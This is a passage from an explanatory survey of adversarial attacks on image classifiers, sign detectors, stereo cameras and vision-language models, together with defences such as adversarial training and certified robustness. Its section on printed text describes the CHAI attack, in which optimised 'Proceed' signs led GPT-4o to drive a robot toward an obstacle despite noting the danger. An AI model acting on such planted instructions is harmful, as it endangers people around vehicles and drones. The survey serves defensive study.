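The first term limits the size of the change, and J measures how far the output of the network f is from the attacker's chosen label y*. The function Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. To place the mask, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places, and then restricted the stickers to those places. They shaped some of the masks to look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

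The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. In stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the road test, they filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

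Black and white stickers made the American classifier read "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames. Graffiti-style stickers that spelled out words worked in 10 of 15 photographs. Stickers made the German classifier read "Speed Limit 80" in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

In these tests, the attacker had full access to a small research model. The researchers also cropped each sign out of the picture by hand, so the system did not have to find it. When they cropped the images less exactly, the average rate at which the attack produced the intended label fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, though the classifiers still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

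### A patch for any scene

The stickers and the turtle each worked for one object. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) removed that restriction with a printed disc that can be designed without knowing the scene. In a demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch is conspicuous and works by giving the network such strong evidence for one class that the rest of the image has little effect on the label.

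If one person designs a patch that works in any scene and posts it online, others can print it. Defences that assume a small change to each pixel do not cover such a patch, because it replaces a group of pixels entirely.

### Early doubts about detectors

Several researchers doubted that these attacks would affect a car. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an early claim that adversarial examples would be harmless to a moving vehicle because its view keeps changing. The turtle and the stop-sign stickers showed that classifiers could be fooled even as the view changed. But *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that the sceptics then showed the stickered signs to object detectors, which recognised them correctly.

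Eykholt and colleagues later modified their method and fooled the YOLO detector. By 2024, at least five groups had demonstrated sticker or poster attacks on sign detectors. Most tested only models from the research literature, so it was unclear how well the attacks would work on cars on sale.

### Attackers without access to the model

Carmakers and online services do not publish their models, so an attacker has to work without the weights. The attacker can train a substitute model, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF detector, and rely on its adversarial examples also fooling the target.

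In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They had uploaded the training data, a set of handwritten digits, but the companies' software chose and trained the models, which the researchers could not inspect. They had the service label 100 images and trained a substitute model on the answers. They then made new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, and had those labeled too. After three rounds, each of which doubled the number of images, they had used 800 queries. Adversarial examples computed on the substitute then fooled the Amazon model 96% of the time and the Google model 89% of the time, though digits are an easy target and the changes were visible.

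A service that returns probabilities also lets an attacker estimate the gradient directly. Suppose it gives a picture a 0.66 probability of being a stop sign. The attacker adds a faint random pattern u and the probability falls to 0.64; subtracting the same pattern raises it to 0.68. Adding u is evidently a step in a useful direction. For a loss L and a small step h, the slope along u is approximately

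[L(x + h·u) − L(x − h·u)] / 2h.

Measuring this slope separately for each of the 150,528 values in a standard picture would take 301,056 queries per gradient. Averaging over a few dozen random patterns gives a rougher estimate that is usually good enough. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that such a search needed a median of 11,550 queries per image to make an ImageNet classifier return a chosen label. In 2019, Chuan Guo and colleagues tested a simpler search on Google's commercial image-labelling service, counting any change to the leading labels as a success. It succeeded for 70% of 50 test images within 5,000 queries each.

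Some services return only a label. The attacker can then start from a picture that already gets the wrong label they want and change it gradually towards the original, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The picture ends up moving along the boundary between the two classes until it is close to the original. Wieland Brendel and colleagues used this method in 2017 against two recognition services run by the company Clarifai. Labels carry much less information than probabilities, and the label-only version of Ilyas's search needed a median of 2.7 million queries. Later boundary methods reduced the number of queries to thousands or tens of thousands.

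An attacker can afford to send thousands of queries to an online service that charges little per picture, although the operator may notice a long run of near-identical images. With a car, the attacker would have to print a sign and drive past it for each query, so the realistic option is to compute a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the car's model.

### Four commercial cars

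Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested that option on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, they did not name the four, saying only that they were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

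Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers on a sign to prevent the system from detecting it. One was the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. In their original papers, the three attacks transferred between research models at rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. Two of the rebuilt attacks closely matched their published success rates against their own target models, and the third exceeded its published rate.

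The researchers computed each attack on two substitute detectors, which gave six stickered versions of each sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one car doing both. Testing each of these five functions on six versions of the sign made 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

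| Car and sign | Stickered versions tried | Versions that hid the sign in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, stop | 6 | 2 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the other two, the second car missed the stickered stop sign in every run. One of those signs came from the attack with the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling one unnamed vehicle with it. Transfer rates between research models were therefore poor predictors of the results on these cars, and a low average success rate across products is weak evidence that any single product is safe.

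Three runs per combination are too few to measure a success rate reliably. An attack that worked 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of such tests, and one that worked half the time would succeed in all three in 12.5% of them. The 84 failures in 84 runs are stronger evidence taken together, but all the runs took place at one location, at one speed and in one kind of weather. Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate looks high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands on their list, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand's other models behave like the one in the study.

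### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

While looking for an explanation, the researchers found that three of the four cars store a sign once they have detected it. They parked each car, held up a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present in every run. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within 3 seconds of last detecting it, whereas these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

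Because such a car stores a sign after a single detection, stickers meant to hide a sign must work at every moment when the system could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the system only once.

An illustration shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a car has 20 separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that the outcomes are independent:

- hiding a real sign, with a 90% chance of success each time: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% overall;
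- showing a fake sign, with a 10% chance of success each time: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% overall.

The weaker attack succeeds far more often overall. Real detection moments are not independent, because successive frames look similar. The more similar the frames are, the closer both overall success rates come to the rates for a single moment.

Wang and colleagues used a measure that takes distance into account. They divide the approach to the sign into n segments and measure the share of frames f in which an attack works in each. If d is the distance at which the system can first detect the sign, v the car's speed and t the time needed to store a sign, the car has m = d/(v·t) opportunities to store it. Their estimates are

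- hiding: the product of fᵢ^(m/n) over all segments;
- showing a fake sign: 1 minus the product of (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) over all segments.

In outdoor tests with printed stop signs and full access to the model, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues worked in 56.8% of frames on average. They worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car would have time to detect the sign. Their estimated success against a system that stores signs was 6.6%. For another attack, the estimate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. When the researchers transferred the three hiding attacks to other research models, the average dropped from 39.1% of frames to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the real cars. Fake signs from one of the same teams had an estimated success of 64.2% when transferred.

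The match suggests that memory plays a role, but differences between the cars' detectors, which nobody outside the companies can inspect, must also account for part of the result. The first car did not store stop signs, yet none of the six stickered versions fooled it. The only car that any attack fooled was the second, which did store them.

The test was also slow, and the stickers might have worked better at normal road speeds. By the researchers' formula, a faster car has fewer opportunities to store a sign, and the attack must work at every one. If storing takes one second and the sign becomes detectable at 50 metres, a car has about 22 opportunities at 5 miles per hour and about 4 at 30. An attack that works 90% of the time at each opportunity would therefore succeed about 10% of the time at the lower speed and 66% at the higher. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the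 cars, so their prediction that fake signs are easier is still based on research models.

### Altered images against vision-language models

Since about 2023, many commercial products have used vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. An attack on one of these models usually aims to make it describe a different picture from the one submitted. The attacker cannot inspect the product's model, but can download several public image encoders, the components that turn a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. The attacker adjusts the pixels of, say, a street scene until the encoders produce numbers close to those for a chosen target picture, then submits the altered scene to the product.

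*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tested this on three commercial models. Its attack compares many small crops of the two pictures instead of the whole pictures, and averages over several crops at each step to steady the gradient. It succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-5, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% on Claude 4.0, compared with 98%, 83% and 8% for the method it improved on. An attack counted as a success if another language model judged the product's description close enough to the target picture, a looser standard than producing a specific wrong label.

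These tests sent digital files directly to models in products already in use. The rates are far higher than for stickers on cars, probably mainly because the images don't pass through a camera and the attacker controls every pixel. The gap between 30% and 100% also shows that two models with comparable abilities can differ greatly in their vulnerability to the same transferred images. None of the companies has published enough about its image encoder to explain the difference.

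### Printed text that a model follows

Vision-language models can read text in images, so an attacker can target them with written instructions instead of computing gradients. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed instructions in view of drones and vehicles that used such a model to make decisions. In one scene, a car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it. A sign in the picture reads "Proceed", which the attacker hopes the model will treat as a command.

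Holding up a sign is often not enough. A plain "Proceed" sign did not change the model's decision to stop, but the same word in different colours did. The attack therefore searches for both wording and colours. First, a language model proposes many wordings, and the attacker keeps those that work across several pictures of the scene. A second search then varies the colours of the letters and the background. The attacker needs the target model's answers and a description of its task, but not its weights.

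Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller public one. The tasks were choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from a drone, and choosing a driving action. They also printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows give results for pictures that were not used to design the signs.

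| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show that the weaker model often chose the wrong driving action anyway, and adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely made these mistakes without a sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute its higher rates on new pictures to its better reading of text, so in this respect the more capable model was easier to mislead.

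Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, GPT-4o chose the crowded roof 6.3% of the time when the researchers optimised only the colours of a poorly chosen text. The rate was 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain black and white, and 72.8% with well-chosen words and optimised colours. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some passers-by would find harder to understand.

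The model's written explanations show that it recognized the danger despite the sign. In one run with the robotic vehicle, GPT-4o described the obstacle, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then concluded from the words "PROCEED ONWARD" that it was safe to move. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which corrupts what a model detects, the sign caused an error after correct detection, so better object recognition would not have prevented it. A driving system also cannot ignore all text, because it has to act on real signs. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the researchers propose filters that check text before the system acts on it, and some way of authenticating instructions.

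The experiments tested research software for driving and drones, and most of the scenes were simulated or digitally edited. The vehicle was a laboratory robot, and no car on sale was tested. The language model was a commercial product, but it was not sold for this task.

### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Sign recognition is one of several tasks that vehicles give to cameras. Another is judging distance. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images. If the lenses are a distance B apart and have focal length F, measured in pixels, an object whose position differs by D pixels is at a depth of

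Z = F·B / D.

The software finds D by looking for the piece of the right-hand image that best matches a piece of the left-hand one. A repeating pattern has several equally good matches. For a hypothetical camera with F·B = 84 and an object 7 metres away, the correct difference D is 12 pixels. If stripes on the object repeat every 4 pixels, differences of 8 and 16 pixels fit equally well, and the software may report a distance of 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

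*DoubleStar* (2021) attacked stereo depth estimation with two light sources, each aimed so that it appeared brighter to one of the lenses. The software matched the two bright spots as one object and reported a nearby obstacle where there was none.

*DepthVanish* (2025) found that a patch with a simply repeated pattern barely changed the estimated depth, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reported that existing patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between depth models.

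*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) reported much stronger effects from simple repeating patterns, without using machine learning. It traces the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and align the two images. Patterns chosen to exploit this gave the researchers fairly fine control over the estimated depth of a real obstacle. The contrast with the 7.1-metre result suggests that the choice of pattern decides the outcome, though the two studies also used different set-ups.

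The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) explains that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of the car seem closer than it was. Their tests covered two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo images with laser measurements, and two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a driving test with a real vehicle, half a second of exposure to the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers tested higher speeds, up to 40 kilometres per hour, only in the driving simulator CARLA.

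The cameras are commercial products, but the braking result comes from a research set-up. A carmaker's own system might combine the camera with radar or ignore such a short disturbance. Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new one that uses the similarity scores between the two images to detect and suppress suspicious depth readings. Nobody else has yet reported testing it.

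Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A manufacturer that considers sabotage unlikely therefore has more reason to fix this fault than the faults that most other attacks on perception exploit.

### How much the threat matters

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on small perturbations had become disconnected from real security problems. They looked for situations in which an attacker would need to keep a change imperceptibly small, and found few convincing ones. In their best-known example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it, knock it down or carry it away. Wind and vandals sometimes do the same, so a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway. Once it can, adversarial stickers add little further risk.

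*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, makes the related argument that research has concentrated on unusually skilled attackers and neglected ordinary ones. It compares the assumptions of research papers with what security companies encounter, and finds that real attackers prefer low-effort methods and guesswork. One of its main examples is the phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues also describe.

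Those who take the threat more seriously reply that such opponents may not be rare. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could closely approximate a car's vision model by studying the vehicle, and that stickers resembling graffiti would not arouse suspicion. This is an advantage over knocking a sign down, since human drivers would report a missing sign but not a scruffy one. *Adversarial Patch* also pointed out that attackers need less skill once somebody has published a working pattern.

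Evasion itself is common. Vassilev and colleagues record more than 80,000 attempts between June 2020 and January 2021 to deceive the face check of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for American government agencies. People wore masks, played deepfake videos or held up pictures of someone else. This shows that there are many attackers with strong motives, but it also supports Apruzzese's point, since none of these methods requires a gradient. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded.

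However, the public record is biased toward evasions that companies' other checks catch, because an altered image that passes every check goes unreported. The lack of known gradient-based attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened, especially against online filters, where an attacker can easily try again.

The sceptics currently have the stronger case on road signs. A hiding attack failed on most of the cars tried, and covering the sign with cardboard would have hidden it from all of them. Their case is weaker for online services and vision-language models, where an attacker can submit exact pixels, test them in private and copy a successful file without limit. Measured success rates against commercial models are high. Printed commands fall between the two. Like stickers, they need a physical sign, but anyone can write one. How much they matter will depend on how many vehicles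 and robots come to rely on models that read text to make decisions.

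## Worst-case training and proofs of robustness (2017–2020)

An obvious defence against these attacks is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did so in 2014, and it helped against the one-step attack they had trained on, but attacks that took several steps still fooled networks trained this way. Most other defences from those years also failed when attacked carefully enough. Adversarial training with much stronger attacks has held up better, as have certified defences, which supply a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer.

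### The min-max objective

Standard training minimises the average loss on unaltered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average, over all images x with labels y, of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum runs over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker picks δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer picks θ to make that largest loss small. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

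Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks. The worst-case training objective is defined only by a set of permitted changes to an image. If a network's true maximum loss on an image over those changes were close to zero, no attack limited to them could succeed, including attacks that nobody had invented yet.

### One step of training

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training software estimates it with PGD, the attack that takes many small gradient steps. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps, one round of training goes as follows:

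1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random start, with seven steps that each move every pixel value by 2.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the altered images.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a stop sign a probability of 0.66 for "stop", which is a loss of 0.42. The seven steps might push the probability down to 0.10 and the loss up to 2.30. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photograph rather than on the original. When the same photograph comes up again, the software computes a new perturbation, because the old one may no longer do much harm.

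Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation would change as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Madry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds here and relied instead on experiments. Their many restarts of PGD had found perturbations that were far apart and nearly perpendicular but gave similar losses, so it seemed to matter little which one the attack found. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training.

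Network size mattered a great deal. Very small networks that could learn handwritten digits under standard training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Madry and colleagues explained that the boundary between classes must be more complicated when it has to avoid a whole box of permitted changes around each image than when it only separates single points. For CIFAR-10, they made a standard network ten times wider.

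With standard training, the wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After adversarial training its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under attack was:

| Attack, within 8 brightness steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
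| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with standard training | 86.0% |

Undefended networks score close to zero under such attacks, so 45.8% was a large advance in 2017, though the network still misclassified more than half of the images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

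### The cost of training, and a shortcut that can collapse

Seven attack steps require seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so each batch takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the 2017 recipe on their own hardware and estimated that training one CIFAR-10 network would take about 83 hours. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) argued that few people had the computing resources for this kind of training. It used each gradient computation to change both the pixels and the weights, and repeated each batch several times in a row so that the perturbation could build up.

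Wong and colleagues went back to training against attacks that take a single gradient step, which researchers had given up on. They added a random start to the attack and borrowed some general tricks for fast training. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 105 seconds with seven attack steps, 25 seconds with one, and 13 seconds with the "free" method, which computes one gradient per batch, as standard training does. The single-step method therefore takes about twice as long per pass as standard training. Single-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 17 minutes for seven-step training with the same tricks.

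Whether it worked at all depended on small details. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
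| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. Clean accuracy stays around 85%, so a developer who monitors only clean accuracy won't notice the failure.

Their explanation is that training covers too few of the possible changes. Without a random start, a step of 8/255 changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +8 or −8. A step of 16/255 overshoots the limit from any starting point, and clipping brings the changes back to +8 or −8. The network learns to handle these extreme changes but never trains on the smaller ones in between, where PGD finds its adversarial examples. A random start with a moderate step adds those smaller changes to training.

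Even with this remedy, some learning-rate schedules or numbers of training passes can trigger the collapse. Developers can test a small batch with PGD during training and stop when accuracy plunges, but the resulting network is mediocre. In the run without a random start, stopping in time gave 38.86% robust accuracy and 71.14% clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain single-step training as a baseline for judging how well newer methods avoid the collapse.

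Single-step training mainly saves time compared with PGD training. Wong and colleagues concluded that it can be as effective, but in their own table, PGD training with seven steps gave 4.6 percentage points more robust accuracy in the same set-up.

### Robust accuracy that falls as training continues

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images tends to keep improving, or at least not get worse, even after the network fits its training images perfectly, so developers usually train for as long as they can. When Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the software first reduced the size of the weight updates, at the 100th pass through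 the data. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarially altered training images kept falling.

They named this robust overfitting. Unlike the collapse of single-step training, it is gradual and also affects networks trained with many attack steps. It appeared on all four image datasets they tried, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. It was worst on ImageNet, where further training of publicly released models cut robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5% under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and from 37.0% to 5.2% under an ℓ2 budget.

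The finding undercut several years of apparent progress. In 2019, a training method called TRADES had reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial gain over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues showed that this figure depended on stopping training early, since robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they ran TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same network design and attack, scored 57.7%.

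Using the test images to choose when to stop training would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% reached by choosing the stopping point on the test images. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, blanking out part of each image and blending pairs of images. None of these, run to the end of training, did better than stopping early. Larger networks were more robust but still lost accuracy late in training. Only extra images combined with early stopping gave a clear gain, to 59.8%.

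It is still not settled why this happens. Shi, Liu and Cao proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) that a large enough network can fit its adversarial training images almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new images, if the classes are well separated and the budget is suitable. The proof constructs such networks by hand, so it does not imply that ordinary training would find one.

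### Changes outside the training budget

The min-max objective covers only the changes that the developer specifies. Madry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, was at least as accurate at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. PGD tests suggested that the network also withstood large ℓ2 changes, but in 2018 Lukas Schott and colleagues used other attacks and found it highly vulnerable to such changes. An 8/255 budget also excludes stickers and fog.

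### From measurement to proof

An adversarially trained network also comes with no guarantee within its budget, because PGD may miss the most damaging change. For very small networks, software can provide a guarantee by checking every permitted change exactly. Wong and colleagues did this for MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. Strong PGD attacks left a network trained with PGD at 97.66% accuracy, but exact checking proved 96.7%, so the attacks had overstated its robustness by about one percentage point. Exact checking would have taken too long at a budget of 0.3, or for networks trained on harder image collections. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

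Researchers who wanted proofs for large networks therefore had to compromise. Randomized smoothing proves the robustness of a modified classifier rather than the original.

### Randomized smoothing

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues first used randomized smoothing to certify an ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee the method can give. It works with any classifier f. To label an image, the software makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise, far larger than any perturbation the method protects against.

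Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

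R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The certified radius is larger when the noise is stronger and when the vote is more lopsided. But strong noise also obscures the image, which makes a lopsided vote harder to get. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images.

### Why the proof works

In a two-class example, the noisy copies of an image x form a cloud around it, and f labels 90% of them as A. An attacker who adds a small change δ to x moves the centre of the cloud by the length of δ. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of copies labelled A cannot change very much.

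To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues considered every classifier that labels 90% of the original cloud A and asked which would lose the most votes after the move. The answer, from an argument similar to a classic result on statistical tests, is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Everything on the near side is A and everything beyond is B. Only the noise along the direction of δ then matters, and the problem reduces to a single bell curve. The boundary must sit 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. After a move of length ‖δ‖, the share of votes for A is

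Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. A move of 0.3 leaves A with about 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the vote is tied. Every other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well, so the majority answer is safe up to that distance.

The argument depends only on f's votes, so it applies to networks of any size and design. R cannot be made larger without more information about f, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

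### What a certificate leaves out

In practice the vote shares must be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to estimate p_A, then replaced the estimate with a cautious lower value. If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies A, the radius in the example shrinks only from 0.64 to about 0.63. Unlike an exact proof, the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

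The radius is also small for a large image. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by 8/255 is a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2, which is 19 times the radius in the example. A change with a norm of 0.64, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than half a brightness step.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer will not change within a certain radius of the input, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier may mistake a snow-covered stop sign for a speed limit sign with a large certified radius. An attacker can also alter a picture slightly so that the vote is nearly tied and the software declines to answer. This is a more serious problem for a moving car, which cannot pass the picture to a person as a photo-moderation service can. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

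To compare methods, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and its accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying larger radii required more noise, which reduced clean accuracy from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

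### The cost at run time

Adversarial training takes a lot of extra computation, but only during training, while a smoothed classifier needs extra computation for every prediction. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a 2018 graphics card. That is too slow for a car that needs several predictions a second.

Predicting a label without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and accuracy was 65%. The classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images, compared with 4% when it used 1,000 copies and 1% when it used 10,000. *RRISE* (2026) reduces the computation needed for certification by training a second network to predict a conservative estimate of the vote, so that one run of that network replaces thousands of noisy evaluations. This is worthwhile when an operator has many images to certify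 with the same classifier and noise level.

### Bound propagation

Another kind of proof tracks the whole range of permitted inputs through the network. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the bounds at the last layer guarantee that the correct class scores highest, the network is provably robust on that image. The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation ignores that many values cannot reach their extremes together, so the method often fails to certify an image that is safe. Slower methods split the problem into many cases with tighter ranges, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) points out that even these cannot certify ordinary adversarially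 trained networks in a reasonable time. Developers therefore include the bounds in the training loss, which makes networks easy to certify but lowers clean accuracy considerably. Newer methods combine the bounds with PGD examples, and De Palma improves the trade-off further by also training the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

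*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares several certified networks on CIFAR-10. STAPS, SABR and IBP (the plain interval method) all rely on bound propagation. BRONet-L, the paper's own network, uses layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, so if the correct class scores clearly higher than the others, that is enough to prove that small changes to the image won't change the prediction.

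| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| BRONet-L | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.6% | not given | 70.6% |

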